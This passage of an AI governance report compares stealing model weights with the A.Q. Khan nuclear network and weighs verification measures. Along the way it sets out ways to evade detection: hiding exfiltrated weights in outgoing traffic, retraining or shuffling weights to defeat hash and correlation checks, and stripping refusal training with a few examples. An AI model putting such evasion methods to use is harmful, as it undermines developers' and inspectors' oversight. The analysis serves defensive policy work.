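Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is fair, since an outsider could easily miss some of a company's defences or weaknesses. But Faisal notes that the company had conceded much the same thing in a risk report in August. It said that its security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 was not good enough, and that its safeguards did not try to cover sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state attackers. It added that no other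 leading developer met that standard either. A company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness, so this admission is better evidence than the anonymous sources.

Khan was an insider who copied centrifuge designs while working for a URENCO subcontractor. AI companies also have many employees and contractors, some of whom presumably need access to the weights to do their jobs.

The reports suggest that a state with good hackers could probably steal a leading model, and that the developer might not find out. They do not show that any state has done so. After such a theft, the chip accounts in both countries would still balance.

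A private network would have a harder time getting its first copy, because Level 3 is supposed to keep out criminals who have no government behind them. It would probably need an insider or a friendly state to supply that copy. After that, it could copy and sell the weights as often as it liked, whereas Khan's workshops had to make new centrifuge parts for most of Libya's order.

### Distillation is a different route

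In September 2026 the US government issued an advisory about distillation by six Chinese companies. In distillation, a company asks another company's model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers to copy the original's abilities. The company never obtains the original model's weights, although people sometimes call this stealing a model.

Because distillation involves training, compute-based verification has some chance of catching it. How much chance depends on what the company starts with. Training takes about six operations per active weight for each token, three times as many as inference. Suppose the company trains a model with 100 billion active weights from scratch, on 10 trillion tokens of text that include the copied answers:

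6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations

That is six times the limit in the 2025 draft agreement and would occupy about 1,700 chips for 100 days, so inspectors should be able to find it.

But many companies already have a capable model and want to improve it. Training that model on 10 billion tokens of copied answers takes far less:

6 × 10^11 × 10^10 = 6 × 10^21 operations

This is below 10^22, the point at which the draft would require approval and monitoring, so the company would not need permission if the agreement counted only the new training. Counting all the compute that had gone into the model would probably put the total over the limit already. Whoever writes the rules would have to choose which to count.

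Distillation also leaves evidence with the developer of the original model. All the questions pass through the developer's servers, so the developer can record them and close suspicious accounts. Under Shavit's design, an inspector could also examine the new model's training data and might recognise another model's answers in it. These checks aren't foolproof, since one company can spread its questions over many accounts, but they give both the developer and the inspector something to look for.

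A distilled model imitates the original, so it may be nearly as good at the tasks its makers asked the original about but noticeably worse at others. A stolen copy has all the original's abilities from the first day, and the thief can modify it without the developer's knowledge.

A state could also combine the two. With a copy of the weights on its own chips, it could generate as many answers as it wanted and use them to train a smaller model that takes less compute to run. The developer would see none of the questions. Inspectors might notice the training if it were large enough, but in the compute accounts it would look like the state's own work.

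## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Inspectors who count chips can miss a copied model, just as inspectors who counted uranium missed Khan's drawings, because neither count tracks copied information. But buying a set of weights is very different from buying a centrifuge design, and some of the differences make AI easier to police. Hardly anyone has compared the two at length, so much of the argument must rely on the nuclear record and on arithmetic about chips.

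### What the holder of a copy can do

Libya had plans for a bomb but no way to build one. Someone who obtains a model's weights already has the finished model, so the closest nuclear equivalent would be a finished bomb that its owner could duplicate at almost no cost.

Running a model takes chips and skilled people, which many countries lack. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud data centres and that only 30 of them offer AI chips there. This shortage would stop a poor country from offering a copied model to its whole population, but it would not stop a government from buying 16 chips, which is enough to run a model with a trillion weights.

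Lack of skill is also less of an obstacle than it was for Libya, whose technicians had no practical training in running a centrifuge. By 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, so engineers almost anywhere can practise on free models before running a stolen one. A stolen model might depend on its developer's private software, or on a make of chip the thief does not have. Solving these problems would probably take a competent team weeks or months.

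The holder can also undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. Gomes cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples can do this in minutes.

A copied model does not give its new owner the ability to make the next one. Lohn (2026), in testimony to a US congressional commission, listed the algorithms and tacit knowledge used in training as things China may want to steal, alongside weights and chips. Iran gained more from Khan in this respect, because it learned to build centrifuges and then to modify them. However, a model that is good at research could help its new owner work out how to train a successor, which a centrifuge drawing could not do.

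A thief who already has chips also needs no shipment that could be intercepted, as the centrifuge parts on the BBC China were. Sherman (2026) argues in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls have historically worked far less well on software and data than on physical goods.

### How long a copy stays useful

Model weights go out of date faster than warhead designs, which is probably the most reassuring difference between the two cases. AI models rarely stay impressive for two years. The warhead plans that Libya received around the start of 2002 described a device China had tested in 1966, but a country with good enough factories could still have built it.

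Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index on how quickly this happens. The cost of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Hardware costs were falling by about 30% a year, which over those 23 months accounts for only a factor of two:

0.7^(23/12) ≈ 0.5

The remaining factor of about 140 must have come mostly from better software, smaller models and lower profit margins. A thief who stole GPT-3.5 in 2022 would have had a model that was expensive to run for tasks that other models could do cheaply by 2024.

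But a model goes out of date only in comparison with other models. A model that can find flaws in a power grid's software keeps that ability, and whether it remains dangerous depends on how fast the grid's owners fix those flaws. An agreement would also make models go out of date more slowly, because its purpose is to hold back newer ones. In Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, developers pause in the mid-2030s with AI at about the level of the most brilliant humans and stay there for roughly ten years. A copy stolen at the start of that pause would still be close to the best model available at the end.

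### Brokers

No dealer in stolen model weights comparable to Khan has come to light, but this is only weak evidence that none exists. Khan's network first sold to Iran in 1987, and the public did not learn about Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz until 2002.

A better reason to doubt that such a market will grow is that anyone who buys a file can copy it and sell it in competition with the original dealer, so the price would probably collapse after a few sales. Khan's customers, by contrast, kept coming back for parts, repairs and advice. Free published models also satisfy many buyers who might otherwise pay. A broker could still make money from the first sale, or from helping customers run what they had bought.

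Smuggled chips already have a large market. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. Indictments and press investigations document nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

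Chip smugglers' methods resemble those of Khan's middlemen. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers to hide their destination. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted chips diverted to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Malaysia is also where SCOPE made parts for Libya's centrifuges.

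C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips through companies without proper credentials. That is far too few to train a leading model, but if each chip had as much memory as an H100, they could run three copies of a trillion-weight model.

### The case for watching production anyway

Khan's customers could buy designs and sample machines, but to make fissile material quickly enough to be useful, they had to build halls full of centrifuges, which inspectors could look for. Defenders of compute monitoring can argue that chips serve the same role for AI, since a copied model does nothing until someone runs it on them.

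This bottleneck would matter most to a state that wanted to use AI throughout its economy and government. Chan (2026), in *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge*, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through manufacturing, health care, education and government, and are not aiming mainly at artificial general intelligence. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that China lacked the computing power to run and deploy models widely, even after the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Stealing a better model would not give China more computing power.

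Controls on training also limit what there is to steal. Nobody can copy a model that can design a new pathogen if no such model has been trained. An AI agreement might have an advantage here over the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan, the source of Khan's designs, was outside the treaty, whereas an agreement between the United States and China would include the countries with most of the leading developers. The advantage is smaller if the agreement lets those developers keep training better models in monitored data centres, because thieves would then know where to find the most valuable models.

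The comparison between chips and fissile material fails at small scale. A centrifuge hall one hundredth the size of another takes a hundred times as long to produce enough uranium for a bomb, and its owner has no bomb until then. A developer with one hundredth of the chips can run only one hundredth as many copies of a model, but each copy is just as capable.

The table shows how this works for the hypothetical trillion-weight model. It assumes that chips run at 10% of full speed and that each agent produces 50 tokens a second, so each chip supports about ten agents.

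| H100-equivalents | Agents working around the clock | Power for the chips alone |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 160 | 11 kilowatts |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 700 kilowatts |
| 29,000 | 290,000 | 20 megawatts |
| 500,000 | 5 million | 350 megawatts |

Inspectors would have a good chance of finding the last of these if it were in one place, because it would draw 350 megawatts, about a third of the output of a large nuclear reactor. They would have almost no chance of finding the first. So chips are a bottleneck for uses that need millions of agents, but they barely restrict a task that 160 agents can do.

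### Who found Natanz?

Some advocates of compute monitoring describe nuclear inspections as more successful than the record supports. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of chip registries, licences and hardware limits that would let governments stop large training runs. It calls the IAEA a vital role model and says the agency's system has "repeatedly detected violations". For example, the paper says the system uncovered Iran's undeclared enrichment facilities in the early 2000s.

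Al Ramiah and colleagues write of the IAEA "uncovering" the plant at Natanz, but they leave out the Iranian exile group whose announcement led the inspectors there. The IAEA's system arguably includes outside tips, since they list open-source intelligence among its methods, but "uncovering" still wrongly suggests that inspectors located the plant themselves.

The North Korean example is sound, since the IAEA's own measurements exposed a false declaration in 1992. But those measurements concerned plutonium from a declared site, where inspectors could take samples. Iran's hidden nuclear programme is the closer parallel to a hidden data centre or a copied model, and someone outside the inspection system had to reveal it.

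The mistake could affect how people design an AI agreement. Al Ramiah and colleagues name weak enforcement against powerful states as the main limitation of the nuclear system. A designer who accepted this would focus on penalties and might assume that inspectors could handle detection.

### A hidden cluster with a copied model

Plan A offers the most detailed public estimate of what a cheating state could hide. In one branch of its scenario, China runs a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the world's total of about 200 million at the time.

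A project that small would fall far behind if it had to develop its own models. In a post on further research, the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* team gives its best guess that having ten times less compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, go six times slower. Its 80% confidence interval runs from 3.5 to 8. If the same ratio held for a second factor of ten, a project with a hundredth of the compute would be:

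6 × 6 = 36 times slower

The covert project would have less than a hundredth of the compute. This helps explain why Plan A's forecasters expect a hidden project to need more than a decade to become decisive. They also assume that ideas for better algorithms will leak to secret projects but chips will not, so their plan lets countries build many more chips while restricting new algorithms.

A secret project moving 36 times slower than the legal developers would need 36 years to match one year of their progress. Stealing a model would remove most of that delay, since copying a one-terabyte file over a gigabit connection takes a little over two hours. The project's 5 million agents would then work at the level of the best legal model, and the project could steal again when a better one appeared.

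Whether 5 million agents are a serious threat depends on the task. The rest of the world could run about 400 agents for each of them, so a hidden project would be unlikely to win an economic race or overtake everyone else in research. With more agents, defenders could also find and fix software flaws first. Having more agents helps less where a single success does great damage, as with an engineered pathogen. The 500,000 hidden chips would also matter more under a stricter agreement that made other countries give up most of their chips, because they would be a much larger fraction of the total.

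The estimate of 5 million is rough. If leading models in 2029 used ten times as many active weights, the same chips would run only 500,000 agents. But the project might have more chips. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post quotes the group's estimate that if China started diverting chips a year before the deal, it could get between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for later detection. Epoch AI's median for past smuggling is already above the 500,000 chips in the scenario. Inspectors could trace some of those chips from sales records, but smugglers routinely falsify such records.

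Plan A does address theft. Its developers stop scaling up until they are confident that they can protect their weights, and resume in January 2030. The AI Futures Project says the date could slip without harming the plan, but the plan depends to some extent on the parties eventually agreeing on whether theft is possible. The AI Futures Project lists that question as a research priority, along with finding better limits on what a project could gain from distillation.

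In the scenario, according to Astral Codex Ten, data centres have so little outside bandwidth that sending out the weights would take decades, and guards search people for USB drives. These measures are meant to stop an AI from escaping, but they would also stop a human thief. They don't address copies taken before the agreement began.

### Thieves, sellers and who might complain

Khan stole URENCO's designs and later offered to sell them to Iran and Libya. Theft and sale differ in who has a reason to raise the alarm.

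A theft has a victim who may complain, but Britain and West Germany did not learn for years that Khan had taken their secrets too.

The people who know about a secret sale are not harmed by it, so they have little reason to report it. Khan wanted the money and Libya wanted the centrifuges, so both kept quiet, and the warning had to come from spies inside the network.

AI developers have already complained loudly about others extracting their models. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of industrial-scale campaigns to extract American models, according to a memorandum described in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The campaigns used distillation, and Kratsios said the resulting models did not match the originals' full capabilities.

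That theft was unusually easy to notice because the questions had passed through the developers' own servers. A developer might never find out that someone had copied its weights. If it did, it might prefer not to tell its customers and investors. Its government might also stay silent to keep watching the thief, as the CIA did with Khan. A public accusation would need evidence that the other country was running a copy of that model, which would be hard to get without access to that country's chips or the model's answers.

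Still, rivalry would help expose theft, since the United States and China would each have every reason to accuse the other of stealing from its companies. A gift to an ally is more worrying for inspectors. If a country lawfully trains a model and quietly passes the weights to a friendly government, both governments have a reason to hide it, and both countries' chip accounts still balance.

A thief could also pass stolen model weights on to others, even after being publicly accused. British politicians were openly discussing Khan's theft in 1979, but that did not alert anyone to Iran's purchase of centrifuge drawings from his network eight years later.

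### What critics of the nuclear analogy say

Several writers think people should stop comparing AI to nuclear weapons, or at least do it much more carefully. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes an essay in which Christopher David LaRoche and Ankit Panda argue that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve. They are right, and publishing a model's weights is an even more extreme transfer than Khan's sales. The developer announces the release, so inspectors don't have to detect it, but nobody can reverse it.

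In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) discuss what eight decades of nuclear governance can teach, and argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks. The Khan case supports this. Better control over who could enter the plant at Almelo or read the German centrifuge documents would have done more good in 1974 than more IAEA inspectors. Protecting model weights is likewise a job for companies and their governments, and they could start without a treaty.

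Other critics object that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, calls it a category error to apply arms control's method of counting and capping weapons to such a technology. It says the contest is over industrial inputs, including computing power, chip factories and talent. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* likewise calls the nuclear analogy a conceptually flawed basis for AI policy because AI is a general-purpose technology.

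These are strong objections to treating a chatbot like a warhead. They weaken the comparison with Khan much less, because it requires only that inspectors monitor the making of something that others can get by transfer. If anything, AI's general usefulness makes the problem worse, since a room full of AI chips could be doing almost anything, while an undeclared centrifuge hall has very few innocent explanations. A particle of highly enriched uranium also needs explaining, and using a stolen model leaves no comparable physical trace.

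Panda and James McKeon make the more practical criticism that people who work on AI verification tend to confuse IAEA safeguards with arms control treaties, under which countries check each other's compliance with negotiated limits, such as a maximum number of missiles.

When the United States and the Soviet Union counted each other's missiles under arms control treaties, both already had the technology, and neither could duplicate a missile by copying a file. An agreement between the United States and China to limit AI training would resemble those treaties politically, but inspectors would face the IAEA's difficulty in detecting transfers, because a trained model can be copied that way.

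Panda and McKeon also warn against designing verification around the worst case, and think politics has been a bigger obstacle than technology. Their warning is a fair reason not to make too much of the Khan comparison. An agreement that misses a few copied models could still be worth having if it prevents many dangerous training runs, just as safeguards were worth having despite their failure in Libya, but negotiators should know which risk they are accepting.

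*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives an example of how governments settle such questions. In early 1963, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was offering three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both figures were political judgments about how much uncertainty to tolerate, not seismologists' calculations. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the kind that needed intrusive inspection. AI negotiators could similarly limit training and leave copied models out of the agreement.

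Daley thinks arms control offers useful methods for AI but is a poor guide to strategy. Some nuclear agreements worked because both sides accepted that they were roughly equal and equally vulnerable. If a lead in AI could become permanent, the leader would have little reason to accept monitoring. Daley therefore considers a modest bargain in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance, so that neither surprises the other. Declarations would work reasonably well for a model that takes months to train, but they would give no warning if a country copied one overnight.

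Daley mainly argues that solving one verification problem can make another worse. More access gives inspectors more confidence, but it also exposes more secrets, and better AI tools let inspectors infer more from what they see. This is a problem for a regime worried about stolen weights. Khan got his 16 days with the German designs because someone needed a translator, and inspections would give many more outsiders a legitimate reason to be near the weights.

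## What would let an AI agreement detect transfers

Investigators can look for a transfer at its source, along its route or at its destination. The Dutch had a chance to stop Khan while he worked at FDO, officials took centrifuge parts off the BBC China in Italy, and inspectors eventually reached Natanz. Inspectors under an AI agreement could look for copied weights at the same points, but most proposals concentrate on other violations. *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, for example, examines ten ways to detect unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres, but a state could run a stolen model in an authorised data centre without committing either violation.

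Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for counterparts to 24 of the IAEA's tools in AI model development and compute. Krawec thinks researchers could soon build a public database of news, leaks, papers and shipping data about AI. Lists of the hardware in each data centre would be much harder to get, because they require an international body with the power to demand them.

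The table applies the same exercise to copied weights. The pairings are inferences from how each nuclear repair works, not Krawec's.

| Nuclear repair | AI counterpart | What it would observe | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling enrichment plants as sealed black boxes | Letting customers use a model online while the developer keeps the weights | Who uses the model and what they ask | Yes, for closed models |
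| Export controls on designs and equipment | Export licences for weights | Transfers a company asks permission to make | The United States issued a rule in January 2025 and abandoned it in May |
| Stopping ships | Limits on data leaving a data centre, and searches at its doors | Weights on their way out | Not in a form that foreign inspectors can check |
| Laws against private traffickers | A duty on every state to outlaw trade in stolen weights | Nothing directly, but police would have grounds to investigate | Only general laws on hacking and trade secrets |
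| The Additional Protocol's wider access | A right to ask which model a chip is running | Copies on chips that inspectors can reach | No |
| Environmental sampling | Comparing a suspect model with one reported stolen | Whether one came from the other | Some of the technology |
| Trade reports and whole-state evaluation | Combining theft reports, chip sales, open sources and intelligence | A state with a model it does not seem to have trained | Only what governments do for themselves |

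### Weight security that a rival can check

Scher and Thiergart warn that strong security for model weights "may be the only chance to monitor inference". Anyone running even one unknown copy would escape the monitoring. If the weights never leave a few data centres, inspectors at least know where all the copies are.

Ordinary security protects a developer from outsiders, but an agreement also requires safeguards against insiders copying the model. Those insiders include the government that hosts the data centre, which might want to give the model to an ally. The other parties must be able to confirm that the safeguards work.

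In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that this way of confining weights would take one to five years to develop, and that security against the most capable states could take many years. The lower end of their range now looks optimistic, since two leading developers were still at or below RAND's third security level in December 2026.

A limit on outgoing data is probably the easiest protection for a rival to check. Inspectors could test a device on the outgoing cable without seeing the weights. But the limit has to leave room for customers. Take the hypothetical trillion-weight model again, with agents that each produce 50 tokens a second at about four bytes per token. A site running 290,000 agents sends out:

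290,000 × 50 × 4 = 58 million bytes a second

If a thief could hide the weights in 1% of that traffic, the whole one-terabyte file would be out in:

10^12 ÷ 580,000 ≈ 1.7 million seconds, or about 20 days

The same trick would take about 16 years at a site with only 1,000 agents. A bandwidth limit could therefore protect a new model used only by researchers, but it would do much less for a popular commercial one. An agreement might require developers to keep their most dangerous models at sites with few users.

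Developers would also have to let a rival's inspectors see some of their defences. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, lists this trade-off between transparency and security among the main difficulties of AI verification. To limit this exposure, foreign inspectors could check only the cables and the searches at the doors, while domestic auditors check the internal network. The rival would get less assurance but learn less about how to break in.

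Scher and Thiergart mention two other possibilities. Developers could encrypt the weights so that only certain chips can decrypt them, although those chips might not be secure enough. More speculatively, a monitored data centre could perform a small part of every calculation, such as a single layer of the model. A copy without that layer would be useless unless the thief could reconstruct it, which someone with all the other layers might be able to do.

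### A duty to report theft

Britain and West Germany did not know for years that Khan might have taken their centrifuge designs. An AI agreement could prevent such a delay by requiring developers to report a suspected theft to their governments within days, and governments to tell their treaty partners. Inspectors would then know which model to look for and roughly when someone took it.

The closest existing proposals are weaker. Scher and Thiergart suggest shared, anonymous channels for reporting AI incidents, including cybersecurity breaches. Krawec suggests that developers voluntarily publish incident reports, much as states can volunteer extra trade data to the IAEA, and rates the feasibility of this as medium because it depends on the companies' goodwill.

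A victim would have several reasons to stay quiet, besides embarrassment and the wish to keep watching the thief:

- The report might show that the developer had broken its own security obligations. Under Plan A, developers cannot resume scaling up until they are confident that their weights are safe, so admitting a theft could cost them months.
- The main suspect might be a treaty partner, in which case the report would tell the thief that someone had noticed, and perhaps how.
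- The developer might have only a strange login record and no proof that anyone copied anything.

Penalties could be lighter for prompt reports of theft than for late ones. A government that did not want to alert the thief could give a neutral secretariat a sealed, dated report to open later. The report would prove that the government had not hidden the theft, though its partners would not be warned until the report was opened.

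Employees should also be able to report suspected transfers directly to an authority outside their company. Frits Veerman warned his own company about Khan and probably lost his job partly because of it. He would have had a better chance with an outside authority.

No reporting duty would expose a secret gift or sale.

### Export controls on weights

The United States has tried to license the export of model weights like other sensitive technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025) created a new control category for the weights of the most advanced closed models. According to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, the category covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Companies would need a licence to send these weights to any country. Officials would normally approve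 licences for 18 allies and partners and refuse them for everywhere else.

The rule did not cover published weights, and it put no new restrictions on letting foreigners use a model online. American developers could store weights abroad to serve foreign customers, but they would have to meet security conditions in riskier places.

According to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump administration charts new path on AI export controls*, these would have been the first export controls on model weights. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days before then the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). It argued that the requirements would have stifled innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries, and it promised to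 formally repeal and replace the rule.

The rule would have given American officials a record of lawful transfers, including those to allies, which would have been useful to an inspector if the United States had shared it. It would have done little about theft, because thieves would not have applied for licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned that stolen weights "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously". The threshold would also have become less useful over time. Anthropic said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which would put them below the rule's threshold.

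The US government used export controls on AI models in a different way in 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order received at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company concluded it had to disable both models for everyone. Within seven hours, ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported that it had done so.

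*Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Egan, 2026) describes the export controls on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as "unprecedented". Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards. It objected that the method had revealed only minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions after reviewing the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). It did so on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day (Xinhua, 2026, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*).

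The order took effect within hours because customers were using copies that Anthropic could switch off, so no one had to intercept a file. Anyone who had already stolen the weights could have kept using them during the 18 days when paying customers could not.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that the US administration had not released its framework for advanced models by October, so outsiders could not tell whether it prevents sharing models with foreign governments. Chip accounts would not reveal such sharing.

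### Why a file is harder to stop than a ship

The BBC China had a name and a destination, and officials had time to consult Germany and Italy before it docked.

A thief could transfer a stolen model in a couple of hours. The thief can encrypt the file, split it into a thousand one-gigabyte pieces and send them through different countries. Each piece would look much like a backup or a film to a network operator.

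Blocking one transfer of a stolen file achieves less than seizing one shipment of parts. After Italy seized the five containers, Libya didn't have those parts, and the network would have had to make them again. A thief whose transfer fails still has the file and can try again the same day.

The best place to stop the weights is therefore the exit of the data centre. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) similarly argues that developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them, and that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious chokepoint, since even a stolen model needs them to run.

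### Which model is the chip running?

It is very hard to verify that a country has no stolen models, because inspectors would have to search everywhere. Verifying that every model on a particular set of chips has a known origin is more manageable. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a Safe AI Forum paper by Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), examines how governments could turn their goals into concrete claims of this kind that the other side can check.

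Scher and Thiergart describe most of the necessary steps. Inspectors re-run parts of a declared training run and compute a hash of the final weights. When a chip loads a model for inference, a secure part of the hardware computes a hash of that model's weights. If the two hashes match, the model on the chip is the one whose training the inspectors checked.

An agreement could extend this into a general rule that every model needs a documented history. Inspectors would keep one list of hashes for models whose training had been verified and another for published models that anyone may use. A company that retrained a published model would declare the extra training. If a chip loaded weights whose hash was on neither list, the chip's owner would have to explain where they came from. A thief would have to lie or admit the theft, and inspectors would not need to know whose model it was. Models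 trained before the agreement would be a problem, because their developers may not have kept complete records.

The rule would need nearly every chip to report automatically. Suppose a state has 500,000 declared chips and runs a stolen model on 16 of them. Checking 50 chips at random would be enough to catch a large training run, but it would find the stolen model only about 0.2% of the time. To have a 95% chance, inspectors would have to check a share *f* of the chips such that:

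(1 − *f*)^16 = 0.05, so *f* ≈ 0.17

That is about 85,000 chips.

Baker and colleagues think that security features built into chips could eventually give the clearest view of what the chips are doing. But these features have serious problems, such as one side not trusting the suppliers, and some existing chips might need replacing. Devices outside the chips, such as power meters, could be easier to add to existing data centres.

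A power meter is a poor way to identify a stolen model, though. Scher and Thiergart think that within two years of starting work, inspectors could learn to recognise the power signature of a particular model running on particular chips. But two models of the same size and design would presumably have similar signatures, so a state could declare a stolen model as its own.

Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the hardware methods until researchers make substantial progress. Their design also wouldn't cover a stolen model running on only sixteen chips. Covering clusters that small would mean monitoring many small companies and universities.

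Researchers and companies are at least taking an interest in verification. Shih and colleagues discuss verification based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and conclude that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing. According to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, in the newsletter Amodo, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support work on tools for pacing AI development.

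### Libya's bomb plans and the reference problem

When Libya gave up its weapon documents in early 2004, the IAEA had to establish what Libya had bought without teaching its own inspectors to build a bomb. It put the documents under seal, and only selected experts read them before they went to the United States.

This arrangement worked partly because Libya was cooperating. It also helped that experts from countries that already had nuclear weapons could recognise a warhead design and learn little from it. Paper documents were easy to seal in a box, although nobody could be certain that the box held the only copy.

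Inspectors looking for a stolen AI model may have a harder time finding someone who can safely compare it with the original. The most obvious reference is the original weights, but giving them to inspectors creates another opportunity for theft. The developer's engineers could make the comparison safely, but a state accused of stealing from an American company would be very unlikely to let that company's engineers into its data centres.

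A hash avoids the danger because nobody can reconstruct a terabyte of weights from a few dozen characters. The developer could give a stolen model's hash to every inspector. But changing a single weight produces a different hash, so a thief could defeat the check with a few minutes of extra training. Under the rule that every model needs a history, the altered model would still stand out because its hash would be on neither list. Without that rule, inspectors would have no reason to investigate a model whose hash didn't match.

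A small sample of the weights might be more robust. If an inspector compares 10,000 weights from the same positions in two unrelated models, their correlation should be close to zero, with random variation of about:

1 ÷ √10,000 = 0.01

A lightly retrained copy would have a correlation close to 1. The sample is only 10,000 weights from a trillion-weight model, so leaking it would be almost harmless. But a thief could shuffle the order of the model's internal units, which moves the weights without changing how the model behaves. Inspectors would then need a comparison that ignores order, and probably many more weights. This calculation illustrates the principle and is not a tested inspection method.

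A match could also have an innocent explanation. Two companies that started from the same published model would have similar weights, just as Iran's centrifuges carried uranium particles from their previous owner. Inspectors would have to rule out a common starting model before accusing anyone of theft.

A more thorough comparison would take place inside a sealed computer. The developer loads the original weights, the suspected state loads its model, and code that both sides have approved reports only whether the two are related. Some chips already do something similar in protected areas of memory called trusted execution environments. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that using these to prove two models are the same would take one to four years, and doubted that existing chips were secure enough against a state.

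Finding a computer that both sides trust may be the biggest obstacle. Scher and Thiergart consider building a trusted data centre in a neutral country, but each side would worry that a supplier had hidden a back door in the hardware, and resolving that could take years of joint work. The suspected state might also load a harmless model instead of the one it was using, so inspectors would need a snapshot taken by the chip.

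Human inspectors could do the job sooner under strict conditions. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might live on site for a time and have limited contact with their home countries. If AI is advancing quickly, the secrets they learn could be obsolete within months or a couple of years, whereas a bomb design seen by a nuclear inspector could stay useful for longer.

A jointly built AI system could also examine both models and report only its conclusion. Both sides would have to trust that system, which might be difficult if its purpose was to detect cheating by one of them.

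### Undeclared chips and people who talk

These comparisons don't help if the stolen model is on chips that inspectors don't know about. Export controls should limit the number of such chips, but the agency that enforces US controls is struggling. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) attributes this to the agency's relatively small budget and outdated technology, and finds that even the $450 million the administration has requested for 2027 would not fully solve the problem. IAPS therefore favours methods that private companies can carry out alongside the agency.

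A powerful model in widespread use would also be visible in other ways. Scher and Thiergart suggest that intelligence agencies could estimate a country's AI capabilities from its economy or by testing the systems it offers. They add that some important uses, such as AI development and cyber operations, may be hard to detect. Those two are also among the most worrying uses of a stolen model.

People may be the best source of information about such projects. Baker and colleagues observe that the value of whistleblower programmes depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

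500 people in a secret training project: 1 − 0.98^500 ≈ 99.996%

20 people running a stolen model: 1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%

The 2% figure is invented, and people in a police state might be much more afraid to talk. Even so, copying a model takes fewer accomplices, so it is less likely that one of them will expose it.

Better protection for whistleblowers could make detection more likely. Scher and Thiergart propose offering them asylum and reporting channels that can withstand state surveillance. They also propose holding interviews in neutral places, with guarantees of safety, and judge that the whistleblower and interview programmes could both be ready within a year. Pakistan let the IAEA send Khan written questions but not interview him, so an agreement would need an explicit right to interview people. Baker and colleagues suggest that refusing to cooperate could itself count as a violation.

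National intelligence agencies can start looking for transfers without anyone's permission, but other countries may find it hard to check what they report. The CIA watched Khan's network for years without giving the IAEA information it could use. An AI agreement should give intelligence agencies a confidential way to pass leads to inspectors, and give inspectors the power to follow them up.

Scher and Thiergart mention that a state could use cyber espionage to steal a rival's model and evaluate it. This would reveal what the model can do, but it would also create another stolen copy, so an agreement against theft should avoid it.

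### How much of the gap each measure closes

The order below is this report's own judgement, based on the nuclear cases and the calculations above. The development times are Scher and Thiergart's estimates from 2024.

| Rank | Measure | What it could stop or reveal | What would still get through | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
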